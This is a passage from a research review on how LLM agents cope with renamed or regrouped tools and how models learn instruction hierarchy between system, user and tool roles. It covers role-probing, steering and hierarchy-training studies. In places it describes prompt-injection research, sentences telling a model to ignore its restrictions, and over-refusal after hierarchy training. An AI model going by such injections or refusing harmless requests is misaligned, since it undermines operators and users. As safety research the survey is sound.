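|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| GRPO | Low | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| GRPO | Middle | 76.2 | 78.2 | 63.6 |
| GRPO | High | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 |
| GiGPO | Low | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |
| GiGPO | Middle | 83.0 | 83.0 | 37.8 |
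| GiGPO | High | 86.9 | 82.5 | 69.6 |

Renaming the tools did little harm to the 7B model, but regrouping them could sharply reduce its success rate. With GRPO and the low-information harness, success fell from 55.6% to 2.7%, below the 13.5% that the same model scored without RL. Without RL, the model did better on the new schema (v2.0) than on the old one (v1.0), so the new schema is not inherently harder, and training on the old schema had made the agent worse at using the new one.

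The 3B model was less robust. After GRPO with the low-information harness, renaming alone cut its success from 56.0% to 19.7%, which was still above the untrained model's 7.2%. With the high-information harness, success fell only from 69.7% to 65.6%.

Harnesses with more information usually preserved more of the agents' success, but under GRPO the middle harness preserved more on v2.0 than the high one. Kim and colleagues describe three random seeds for evaluation, so each row may come from a single trained model, and the smaller reversals are weak evidence.

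To find out why the agents failed, the researchers classified the calls that the 7B agents trained with GiGPO made under v2.0. With the low-information harness, 81.2% of the calls were invalid, meaning that they named a tool that did not exist or had the wrong arguments. The rate was 75.1% with the medium-information harness and 4.3% with the high-information one. The agent with the high-information harness had mostly learned to write the new calls, but about a third of its valid calls requested actions that were impossible at that moment.

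In their invalid calls, agents replaced the old name `Go` with names such as `GoTo`, `GoToLocation` and even `GoToDiningTable`, none of which appears in any of the schemas. One agent wrote `navigate_to("countertop 1")`, using a value from the new schema as a tool name. The agents kept the habit of giving each action its own tool more than they kept any particular name. The same 13 tools had appeared in every training task, so an agent could earn the full reward without reading their declarations. Longer descriptions may have kept the agents reading, but Kim and colleagues did not test that explanation.

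Splitting one general clicking tool into five specialised ones produced a similar pattern in WebShop, a simulated online shop. After GiGPO with a low-information harness, the split reduced the 3B model's success rate from 54.7% to 33.5%. With a harness that also displayed the product options selected so far, the rate fell from 65.3% to 61.9%.

None of these agents received any training on the new schema, so the collapse does not show how much retraining would fix it.

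### Retraining for a different harness

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of retraining after a change of harness. They took 3B agents trained with the low-information harness and switched them to one of the richer harnesses, either only at test time or with 100 more steps of RL (20% of the original budget). They compared both groups with agents that had used the richer harness from the start. The schema was v1.0 throughout.

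| When the agent received the richer harness | GiGPO, middle | GiGPO, high | GRPO, middle | GRPO, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only for the test | 69.3 | 67.6 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| For 100 further training steps | 71.5 | 75.9 | 58.2 | 63.3 |
| From the start | 83.2 | 82.1 | 61.7 | 69.7 |

The extra training helped in every case. With GiGPO, however, the retrained agents still trailed those trained with the new harness from the start, by 11.7 points for the middle harness and 6.2 points for the high one. The retrained agents had done more RL in total (600 steps against 500), so a smaller budget does not explain the gaps. Kim and colleagues conclude that developers should settle on a harness before post-training.

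This is the closest these experiments come to measuring how much training a late switch requires, but the switch changed more than notation. The richer harnesses supplied facts that the agent would otherwise have had to discover, such as which tools would work, and the agent had to learn to use those facts. Swapping one set of names for another adds no such information and might need less training.

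Kim and colleagues also do not report how well a fresh model performs after 100 steps with the richer harness, so it is unclear whether the earlier training helped or hindered the switch. They stopped at 100 steps, and the gaps might have closed with more training.

### Surface syntax and the division of actions

In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) made a much wider set of changes. They built a simulated environment with 168 operations in 12 domains, including home heating, car controls and calendars, and wrote 2,748 requests for it. A program converted the original tools into 31 other schemas and checked that each could produce the same actions. An attempt succeeded only if the model carried out exactly the required actions, whatever form its calls took. If a call broke the current schema's rules, the model saw an error and could try again.

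The following table shows how a model would set a thermostat's zone, mode and temperature in four of the schemas.

| Schema | What the model has to write |
|---|---|
| Native | One call to `set_thermostat` with the three arguments |
| Fully merged | One call to `execute`, the domain's only tool, with "set_thermostat" as the operation and arguments such as `set_thermostat::zone` |
| Transaction | Five calls: open a transaction, write each argument separately, then commit |
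| Schema discovery | A call that lists the available methods and their arguments, then a call to `invoke` with the chosen method |

Liu and colleagues tested nine open models on all 32 schemas and two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, on 13 of them. Success ranged from 0% to 97% depending only on the schema.

Changes in surface syntax had little effect on most models. Putting the arguments inside another object, reordering them or deleting the descriptions changed each open model's success rate by at most four percentage points. Even replacing tool names with meaningless strings such as `fn_1748c5` lowered it by at most three points, except in Qwen2.5-7B, which fell from 54% to 27%. The drop was about three points in the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and disappeared in the 32-billion-parameter version.

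Changing how actions are divided among tools and calls hurt performance far more. The fully merged schema lowered scores by a median of 19 points, with Qwen3-30B-A3B falling from 77% to 7% and Gemma-4-12B from 79% to zero. Splitting tools into narrower ones was mostly harmless, unlike in the WebShop experiment, where the agents had first trained on the unsplit version. The transaction and schema-discovery formats brought most of the older models close to failure.

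Newer models handled some schema changes better than older models did, but not all. The two main Qwen3.5 models lost less than five points on the fully merged schema. But their scores fell from over 80% to about 20% when Liu and colleagues put the merged tool's arguments into one shared object, a format resembling the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools). The closed models' scores varied by 32 points between schemas and were lowest when the schema presented all 168 operations at once.

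The distinction also held fairly well in four established benchmarks. Qwen3.5-27B lost 67 points on BFCL, a test of function calling, when Liu and colleagues merged the test's tools, but only one point when they reordered the arguments. Deleting descriptions lowered the score by 23 points, and did more harm than in the simulated environment because BFCL's tools rely on them. These tests gave the model no chance to correct a rejected call, so they probably overstate the losses in software that reports errors.

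In many failures, the model chose the right action but wrote the call in the wrong form. When Liu and colleagues scored the models again, letting the environment carry out invalid calls whenever their meaning was clear, success on the fully merged schema rose by 69 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 38 for Qwen3-4B. The models had typically called an operation by its own name instead of going through `execute`, much as Kim and colleagues' agent had called `navigate_to`. The newest models gained almost nothing from the lenient scoring.

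The conversation history can also reinforce an outdated tool-call format. When Liu and colleagues left the original tool names in a model's earlier calls, the model copied them on its next turn. A developer who changes a schema mid-conversation may therefore need to rewrite the earlier calls as well.

### Training one model on several schemas

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 requests from eight of the domains. One version used only the native schema, and the other rotated through seven schemas, including native and the three difficult ones in the table above. They trained on each version with SFT, using correct sequences of calls, and separately with RL, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The table shows percentage success, averaged over three runs for each kind of training.

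| Schema | Untrained | SFT, native only | SFT, mixed | RL, native only | RL, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 77 | 79 | 69 | 82 | 81 |
| Fully merged | 36 | 47 | 70 | 47 | 79 |
| Transaction | 28 | 18 | 51 | 30 | 62 |
| Schema discovery | 7 | 2 | 74 | 13 | 75 |

More training on the native schema barely improved success on the difficult schemas. Mixed data brought large gains with either training method, and RL achieved them without reducing success on the native schema. Some developers already train their models on several tool formats.

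SFT was less reliable. Training on native examples alone lowered success by 26 points on another schema, which merges each domain's tools into one. After SFT on mixed data, success on the native schema averaged 69% but ranged from 42% to 84% between runs. Part of the drop in performance came from the wording of the requests. In a separate experiment with 500 examples, average success across ten schemas was 68.0% when the requests sounded like ordinary speech and 44.7% when they followed a fixed template. RL used the templated requests without the same losses. However, SFT trained a small set of added weights at a learning rate 200 times that of RL, so the two methods differed in more than the source of the responses.

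*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) also found an advantage for RL over SFT. When the tool `search_map_coordinates` was renamed `search_for_map_coordinates`, a model trained with SFT tended to keep calling the old tool, while one trained with RL sometimes called the new one. Both still made the old call in some of the harder cases.

RL on the native schema did not harm Qwen3-4B the way RL on v1.0 harmed Kim and colleagues' 7B agent. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues' training domains contained 111 tools, while ALFWorld has the same 13 in every task. An agent needs the tool declarations more when the tools change from one request to the next. The two experiments also differ in their tasks, models and length of training, and neither tested this explanation by varying the number of tools.

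When Liu and colleagues used RL on the transaction schema alone, the reward approached its maximum in only about 15 updates. Even without training, adding one sentence that explained the schema raised success from 36% to 64% on the fully merged schema and from 7% to 52% on schema discovery, but only from 28% to 34% on transactions. A developer can therefore try an explanation before training, though the transaction result suggests that some formats need training as well.

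### What the repair depended on

Liu and colleagues ran further experiments with a slightly different mixture of six schemas and concluded that repair by RL works only if the schema appears in the training data, there is no KL penalty, and the environment rejects invalid calls. The evidence for each condition is less uniform than this conclusion suggests, and many of the results come from one or two runs.

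Including the schema in the training data helped. RL without a KL penalty brought schema discovery to 75% with mixed data but only to 20% with transaction data alone. But training on one format sometimes improved performance on another. SFT on transactions raised success on the fully merged schema from 37% to 75%, more than SFT on mixed data did.

The main evidence against the KL penalty comes from schema discovery, the format that the model could barely use at first. With mixed data, success reached 75% without a penalty and only 25% with a coefficient of 0.01, which fits the expectation that a penalty slows a model's departure from its starting behaviour. But the penalty made almost no difference on the fully merged schema, where success was 79% without it and 80% with it. On transactions, mixed data gave 65% without the penalty and 54% with it, while transaction data alone gave 77% and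 74% respectively. Oddly, with the penalty, training on schema discovery itself brought success on that format to just 12%, whereas training on transactions brought it to 49%.

When Liu and colleagues ran a short stage of SFT on the mixed data before RL, schema discovery reached 75% even with the penalty. This agrees with the theoretical argument for introducing a rare format through supervised examples before RL.

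Rejecting invalid calls during RL on transactions improved success on schema discovery, a format outside the training data. Success was 49% if the environment had rejected invalid calls, with or without an explanation, and 8% if it had carried them out. Success on the transaction format itself was about 75% either way, perhaps because the reward also penalised breaches of the protocol. If a harness silently corrects an old format during training, the model may still learn the new one but learn less about obeying schemas in general.

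### Changes the training did not cover

On the four domains held out of training, RL retained 65% of its improvement on transactions and 71% of its improvement on schema discovery, while SFT retained 43% and 67%.

Transfer to new schemas was narrower. Liu and colleagues used SFT on another mixture of seven schema changes and measured the average change in success on different kinds of schema.

| Schemas in the test | Change in percentage points |
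|---|---|
| The changes used in training | +14.6 |
| A stronger version of a trained change | +11.2 |
| New combinations of trained changes | +8.8 |
| New ways of splitting or grouping tools | −2.4 |
| New structures across all domains, including schema discovery | +1.2 |

RL on mixed schemas had equally specific effects in the established benchmarks, raising scores by an average of three points on the altered schemas used in training and 0.3 points on the others. The model had learned particular formats and similar ones, but it still could not follow every equivalent schema a developer might write.

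*One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) makes the same distinction with the example of a weather agent. Training on several interfaces can prepare the agent for renamed tools, but the agent may still overlook a cheaper forecasting tool that appears later. The proposed remedy is to train the model on matched pairs of interfaces, which researchers can construct because they know which new tool corresponds to which old one when they alter a schema.

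Short tests of a new format can be misleading. Before training, Qwen3-4B followed the transaction protocol on 97% of simple, isolated instructions but succeeded on only 28% of full tasks. Liu and colleagues found that testing about 100 real requests ranked the schemas by difficulty much better than isolated-call checks did. Those checks became even less useful after RL, because the model passed nearly all of them on the established benchmarks without improving as much on the tasks.

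### Tool names that small models expect

Tool names matter more to small models. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied four models with three to eight billion parameters. These models often called plausible but nonexistent tools instead of the ones in the prompt, as gpt-oss did in Mavrin's experiments.

Lee and colleagues changed the schema to suit the model. They gave the model a description of each tool, asked it for a name 32 times, and counted how many of the other suggestions were spelled similarly to each one. They replaced the original name with the suggestion that had the most similar spellings, and renamed arguments the same way. Software can then translate the model's calls back to the original names, so the weights do not change.

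Calls to non-existent tools fell by 80%. Llama 3.2 3B improved from 43.6% to 60.6% on a test of whether a model recognises that no suitable tool is available, and Llama 3.1 8B improved from 78.7% to 88.3% on a test of choosing several tools for one request. The method did not always help: Qwen2.5-3B fell from 75.1% to 72.6% on the test of choosing several tools, and taking the most frequent suggestion sometimes worked better.

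Lee and colleagues' experiments show that the models prefer certain names. They attribute these preferences to pretraining, but post-training on tool calls could also have produced them. Liu and colleagues' results limit how far the finding extends, since meaningless names hardly affected any of the models they tested except the 7B one.

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) also leaves the model unchanged, but checks and repairs outdated calls after the model writes them. Translating a name is easy when each old tool has one new equivalent, but harder when one action now takes a sequence of calls, because the software must also keep track of intermediate results.

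### A format that six billion tokens did not teach

In all these experiments, the models could already write some kind of tool call. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) describes one that could not, VectraYX-1B, a Spanish-language cybersecurity model with 1.1 billion parameters. Its training included a phase of about six billion tokens devoted to tool use, with tool examples making up roughly 30% of the mixture. Yet when Santillana gave several checkpoints four to six examples each from the model's own training data, none produced a well-formed call.

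A smaller model in the same family, with 660 million parameters, succeeded on all six examples. Its pretraining included only about ten million tokens of chat and tool examples, mixed into data that was about 65% code and technical text. An automatic benchmark gave the two models almost identical scores for tool use, 65% and 66%, because it counted a tool's name in ordinary prose as a call.

At its earliest surviving checkpoint, the larger model gave the marker that opens a tool call a probability of 43% and wrote well-formed calls for three of five examples, all exact copies of training answers. Training then continued on data that was 90% prose and contained no tool examples. Within 2,000 steps the model wrote no calls, and within 12,000 steps the marker's probability had fallen below one in a million. This is direct evidence that a model can lose an early format when later training never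 uses it, although the loss happened during pretraining and the lost calls were memorised text.

Santillana later repaired the model with 2,202 steps of SFT, which took about 3.3 hours on one GPU and used roughly a thousandth as many tokens as the failed phase. The share of the 269 training examples with output in the correct form rose from 10.0% to 95.9%. On 166 new prompts that required a call, the repaired model got 53.6% right, compared with none before the repair and 42.8% for the smaller model. It also called tools too readily. When a prompt mentioned something like a shell command but asked only a conceptual question, the model answered without a call 17% of the time.

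The cause of the original failure is still uncertain. Santillana attributes the repair to more varied data and a higher learning rate, but in follow-up runs models also learned the format with narrower data and a lower rate. The original finding also rests on a small sample, although chance is unlikely to explain the complete absence of calls across so many checkpoints.

The repair barely moved the vector that represents the tool-call marker, so the model probably had trouble producing the marker at the right moment. *ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the internal activity of other small models showed almost perfectly when a tool was needed, yet the models failed to open a call in more than 80% of those cases. Adding a suitable vector to the activity of Qwen2.5-1.5B, without changing its weights, raised its F1 score (a combined measure of missed and mistaken calls) from 0.18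 to 0.50 and reduced unnecessary calls from 15% to 5%.

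## Measurements of what models have learned about roles

The agents in the tool experiments had clearly learned a convention, because they kept to it after the schema changed. It is less certain that models have learned the instruction hierarchy. A developer may train a model on many conversations with "system" and "user" labels without knowing whether the labels determine which instruction the model follows. The model may instead rely on a cue that usually accompanies them, such as the order of the messages. In that case, it has no ranking of labels that could become fixed, and changing the labels would not test what it had learned.

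### Conflict tests from 2025

The simplest test gives a model two incompatible instructions, one in the system message and one in the user message. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,200 such prompts, built from 100 writing tasks and six pairs of constraints. In one pair, the system message asks for at least ten sentences and the user asks for fewer than five. Each pair also appears with the two constraints swapped, and a program checks which constraint the answer meets.

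The six models complied between 74.8% and 90.8% of the time when they had only one constraint to follow. When constraints conflicted, the share of answers that met only the system message's constraint ranged from 9.6% for Qwen to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini, averaged over several ways of writing the prompts. The larger GPT-4o scored 40.8%. Its score on the short prompts rose from 47.0% to 63.8%, the highest in the experiment, when the system message included an instruction to always follow the constraint.

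Geng and colleagues also found that models preferred some constraints to others regardless of role. This preference cannot fully explain the lowest scores, because a model that always wrote long answers would still agree with the system message half the time. Some answers met neither constraint, but scores near 10% suggest that models also favoured the user's message, perhaps because it came later.

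In *IHEval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 3,538 examples from nine tasks. They compared three versions of each task. The reference version puts everything in one user message, the aligned version divides compatible instructions among the roles, and the conflict version adds a conflicting lower-priority instruction, which some tasks put in a tool result. The table shows average scores for four of the models, all released in 2024.

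| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

Llama could do the tasks but usually failed them when a conflicting instruction appeared. When the system message asked for the verbs in a text and the user asked for a Spanish translation, Llama's score fell from 89.1 to zero. GPT-4o's scores fell much less on average, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy.

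### Scores for newer models

More recent models do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts in July 2026. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model followed the higher-priority requirement.

| Model | System against user | User against tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6 | 93.0 |
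| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025. In *IH-Benchmark*, for example, a refusal can count as success if the system message only prohibits something. Many of its system messages also tell the model to ignore attempts to override them. On a matched set of direct requests, this extra wording raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%, and Qwen 3 235B's from 33.1% to 70.6%. Some of the system messages' authority therefore came from their wording rather than their role.

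The content of the conflicting instruction mattered too. When it came from a tool result, models still followed restrictions on disclosing information in 80.3% of cases, but followed format requirements in only 49.8%. Part of their resistance may come from recognising suspicious requests, because models that simply treated everything under the tool label as data should follow both about equally often.

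Results for the latest models are sparse. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on only 28 to 30 requests each, drawn from a test of safe and unsafe questions. Across all 13 models in the study, telling a model to respect the hierarchy raised the share of replies that visibly did so from 1.32% to 9.12%. The automated judge received only the reply, so it could easily miss a model that followed the right instruction without saying so.

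### Separating the role from the position

A system message usually comes first and also has its own label, so an ordinary conflict test cannot show which of the two gives it authority. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, added a control that puts both instructions in the user message. They define

System Authority Delta = share following the system instruction − share following the same instruction when it comes first in a single user message.

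A positive value means moving the instruction into the system message gives it more influence. Of eight models, Gemma 4 31B had the highest value (+0.45), followed by gpt-oss-20b (+0.20) and the smaller Gemma 4 E4B (+0.19). Two models were close to zero. One of these, Gemma 3 27B, has no separate system role, and its template adds the system text to the user's message. The other three had negative values. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest (−0.29) and followed the system message in 10% of conflicts.

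The comparison changes the number of messages as well as the role, and the number of messages can affect the outcome even when the role stays the same. The negative values therefore do not necessarily mean that the system label reduces an instruction's authority. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, measured these effects separately in 14 open models, using nearly 1.9 million replies. Their tasks included choosing a tool, writing a file and formatting an answer. The table shows how often an instruction won, as a percentage of replies that followed one of the two instructions. Each range covers the models in a family, with reasoning on or off for the Qwen models.

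| Instruction | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two in the same user message | 72–90 | 80–95 | 75–76 |
| First of two in separate user messages | 25–48 | 23–63 | 53 |
| Operator's instruction, sent first in the system or developer message | 6–17 | 12–42 | 63–76 |

When both instructions were in one message, the models strongly favored the earlier one, but this preference often disappeared when the instructions were in separate messages. Most Qwen models then followed the later instruction. When the gpt-oss models acted, they usually followed the operator, the party that deploys the model, which fits their training on the hierarchy. Including cases where the models took no action, gpt-oss-120b followed the operator's instruction 51% of the time and gpt-oss-20b did so 35% of the time.

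In another comparison, Laddha and colleagues put the same operator policy in either the real system or developer message or a user message. When the policy came first and the task involved choosing a tool or writing a file, every model followed the policy less often when it was in the system or developer message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. However, the templates also put tool definitions in that message, so a policy in the user message came after them. The drop did not occur in formatting tasks, which had no task tools.

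The role label clearly mattered for gpt-oss. When the operator's policy came last, the models followed it in about 88% of conflicts if it was a developer message, but in only 54% to 63% if the same text was a user message. Position alone cannot account for that difference, so it is evidence that these models learned a role convention. Some Qwen models scored so low that it is doubtful whether they have a working rule that system messages outrank user messages.

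### Reading roles from a model's activity

Behavioural tests do not show whether a model fails to distinguish the roles or distinguishes them but gives the wrong one priority. To look for the distinction inside the model, researchers use linear probes. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, h. A linear probe is a simple classifier that assigns a weighted sum of those numbers to each possible role and turns the sums into probabilities:

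P(role r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ).

Training the probe adjusts its weights w and offsets b but does not change the language model. If the probe predicts roles well on new text, the model's activity contains information about roles that a weighted sum can extract.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained a probe to identify roles using 250 passages of web text. They put each passage inside the tags for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text in turn, and added filler to keep the positions comparable. Because only the tags distinguished the five versions, the probe had to learn how the tags affect the model's representation of the words inside them. With ordinary conversations, it could have learned the difference in style between user messages and answers instead.

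Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's. The figure for the reasoning was still 83% when they removed all the tags, and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside user tags.

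When user messages in 200 real conversations appeared inside tool tags, probes on four models gave them a 76% to 88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool text. A model can therefore represent the style of a message more strongly than its label.

### Position and the sense of "system text"

For system text, position had the strongest effect. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt at the hundredth token. The probe's probability that text was system text was close to 100% for untagged text at the start, then declined almost steadily. There was no visible jump at the system prompt, which scored only about 5%, although a jump would be expected if the tag controlled the model's internal sense of system text.

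The probes had not learned this pattern from their own training data, where position did not predict role. The model represented early text in much the same way as text with a system tag. This is probably because system messages nearly always come first in a model's training data, so the model can reduce its loss by learning either the position or the tag.

If so, the convention that persists may be a shortcut such as "early text has authority". Renaming the system role while keeping its message first would not affect this shortcut. The model might seem to adapt easily because its behaviour stays the same, even though it has learned little about the new label. Moving a correctly tagged system message later in the conversation could be a much larger change for the model. Later RL would not correct the shortcut if every training conversation still began with the system message. Researchers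 have tried to weaken the shortcut by varying the message's position during training.

Models do not always give earlier text more authority. Laddha and colleagues found that most Qwen models favoured the later of two separate messages, and that gpt-oss was nearly neutral when both had the user role. The probe measures how closely text resembles system text inside the model, not how likely the model is to obey it.

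The probe result also seems to conflict with the advantage that the developer label gave gpt-oss, but Ye and colleagues probed only the system label, which Harmony keeps separate from the developer label. Their shuffled text was also very unlike a normal conversation, and they tested the effect of position only in gpt-oss-20b.

Some evidence suggests that the representation matters for obedience. Using 160 conflicts from *Control Illusion*, Ye and colleagues tried to predict whether the user's instruction would override the system's, based on gpt-oss-20b's activity before it answered. The ratio of the system and user probabilities gave an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens. An AUC of 1 means the scores separate the two outcomes perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the probes to a Qwen and a Gemma model to detect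 prompt injections, which are untrusted text meant to take over a model, and reported AUCs between 0.63 and 0.82. The paper describes that test as exploratory.

A probe's ability to predict the model's choice does not show that the representation it reads causes that choice. Longer or more forceful wording, for example, might change both the probe's reading and the choice. To find out whether the representation controls obedience, researchers have to change the representation directly while keeping the text fixed.

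### How models represent a conflict

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, probed Llama 3.1 8B for information about which of two conflicting instructions it would follow. Some of the 120,000 prompts put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user message. Others put both in the user message and attributed them to people or groups of different standing, such as a chief executive and an intern, or a majority and a minority.

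A probe could predict the outcome of a conflict at the last token of the prompt, with an AUC above 0.89. The probe's weights for conflicts between system and user pointed in a different direction from those for social status, while the weights for the three kinds of social conflict were similar to one another. The model therefore does not seem to represent the system role as just another form of social authority.

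Zeng then estimated how much each instruction contributed, through the model's attention, to the first token of the answer. The two instructions pushed in opposite directions in 25.61% of the conflicts between system and user, and in 16.42% of those between a majority and a minority. Among these opposed cases, the higher-ranked instruction prevailed in 10.92% of the system and user conflicts and 71.74% of the majority and minority conflicts. (The table's caption gives the last two figures as shares of all prompts, but 71.74% cannot be a subset of 16.42%.) This suggests that the model detects the conflict between roles but does not usually resolve it in favour of the system message. The method measures only direct contributions to one token, so it may miss processing that affects the answer indirectly.

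A probe can also predict the outcome without detecting anything about authority. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activity to predict which instruction it would follow, with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, where guessing scores 0.5. But a classifier given only the type of conflict, its direction and the style of the wording already reached 0.80, because some constraints win more often than others. The model's activity added 17 points, and similar probes added 20 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 16 in gpt-oss-20b.

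The probes gave little evidence of one general signal for "the system wins". In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained on one category of constraint predicted outcomes in other categories no better than chance on average. In gpt-oss-20b, the average score was 0.56. Different ways of fitting a probe to the same data also produced very different directions, even though each separated the outcomes well.

Researchers can test cause by steering, which adds a chosen direction v to the model's activity while it writes:

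h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. Zeng used the difference between the model's average activity in social and system conflicts, hoping to transfer the stronger obedience to the system message. On a pair of prompts with opposing word limits, larger values of α made the answer shorter whichever role had asked for a short one. A random direction also had some effect, so this small test did not isolate the authority of the system role.

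Balp-Straffon and colleagues had more success when they averaged the directions from four separate probes and added the result at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. Among coherent answers, compliance with the system message rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance only to 15.6%, so a direction can distinguish the outcomes very well yet have little effect on which one occurs.

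Even the successful intervention does not show that the model normally uses that direction to decide. The test covered four conflicts about style and format, and compliance barely changed in two of the eight combinations of conflict and role. High values of α also distorted some answers. When the system message required the present tense and the user required the past, one steered answer used the future, and the checker counted it as following the system message.

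### Computation on the template's tokens

The template may matter to a model for reasons largely unrelated to ranking its roles. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder, the same tool that Shi and colleagues used, to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They changed the tool's training method because an earlier version had wrongly labelled many shared features as unique to the chat model, and they checked for that error.

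About 40% of the features found only in the chat model were active mainly on template tokens. Many chat-only features had recognisable meanings, including harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own experiences.

Minder and colleagues tested whether the activations on these template tokens affect the answer. They fed the base model's middle-layer activations into the rest of the chat model, but kept the chat model's own activations on the template tokens. They then measured how far the resulting predictions were from the intact chat model's. For the first few tokens of the answer, keeping the template activations closed about half of the gap or slightly more. This was about as effective as adding the half of the chat-only features most specific to the chat model.

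This is causal evidence that much of Gemma's chat behaviour passes through the template tokens, but it does not show that the model depends on those particular markers. By the middle layers, the activations at these tokens also contain information from the preceding conversation, and another marker in the same place might work just as well. The experiment covered one layer of a small model, and a considerable part of the difference remained.

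According to Minder and colleagues, *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong et al., 2025) found that refusals rely on information the model gathers at the template tokens. This could help explain why, in experiments by Lyu and colleagues, removing Llama 2's instruction markers made harmful answers more common even before any fine-tuning.

Some of what models learn about roles does not depend on extra formatting or message position. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) finds that some chat models have internal coordinates that distinguish their own messages from the user's and the system's, though 12 of the 25 models tested lacked them. Writing these coordinates into a user message makes the model identify that message as its own. The effect remained when message positions were matched, and two models, phi-4 and Granite 4.1 30B, had the coordinates without added formatting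 around their own messages.

Replacing the template may therefore disrupt refusals and other chat behaviour, even if the old role labels had little authority. The amount of retraining needed to restore this behaviour depends on whether the model can move the same computation to new markers or has to learn it again. Researchers could test this by training the chat version of Gemma on a new template and checking whether the same features become active on the new markers.

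## Experiments that retrain role authority

Several groups have tried to change which role's instructions a model follows when they conflict, using models already trained for conversation. Their results give some idea of how much training this takes. Most taught or strengthened the usual order, in which the system message takes priority.

### The first hierarchy training

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI paper that proposed the hierarchy, started with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model's format already used special tokens to separate system messages, user messages, model outputs and tool outputs, but the model often gave every message the same priority.

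The training data covered both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible ones, Wallace and colleagues split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts and put them in different roles. The model learned to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. For conflicting ones, it learned to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction were absent, or to refuse if it could not otherwise continue. It learned to ignore every instruction in web pages.

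Wallace and colleagues trained a model on these examples and ordinary training data, using SFT and RL from human feedback. They compared it with a model trained the same way without the hierarchy examples. Training on the examples improved resistance to attacks by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on types of attack that the training data had left out. General ability stayed about the same. Describing the hierarchy in a system message, without training, helped far less.

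The main side effect was over-refusal. The trained model more often refused innocent questions about its system message and harmless requests that looked like attacks.

Wallace and colleagues show that an existing chat model can learn a hierarchy, but they do not report how many examples they used. Geng and colleagues had less success when they lightly fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on ranked constraints, seeing only modest improvement.

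### What a model can learn instead of the role

In Wallace and colleagues' attack tests, the hostile text was usually in a lower-ranked message. A model could therefore score well by detecting suspicious text, regardless of its role. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested for this shortcut in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. They fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on data that followed Wallace and colleagues' method, then gave it system messages containing a restriction, such as a ban on specific investment advice. They added a sentence to either the user message or the system message, telling the model to ignore the restriction.

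A model that attends to roles should refuse less often when the sentence lifting a restriction comes from the system message than when it comes from the user. The original model refused 74% of the time when the system message lifted the restriction and 100% of the time when the user did. After fine-tuning on the hierarchy, the rates were 99.2% and 99.8%, so the training had made the model less sensitive to the role. The test was small, and a system message that cancels its own restriction is odd enough that refusing is not clearly wrong. Still, the nearly equal rates suggest that the fine-tuned model was reacting to the sentence and not to its source.

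For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues used a simpler setting in which the system message always contains a task and the user message always contains data. They wrote about 2,300 training examples for 50 tasks. None contained an attack, but the user messages could be read as either data or a request. In one example, the task is to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user message is "What if humans could live forever?" The correct response is "Hypothetical".

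They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on this data and tested it on attacks collected from two online games, Gandalf and TensorTrust. The table shows how often the model resisted these attacks.

| Training | Gandalf Summarization | Gandalf Ignore | TensorTrust Extraction | TensorTrust Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
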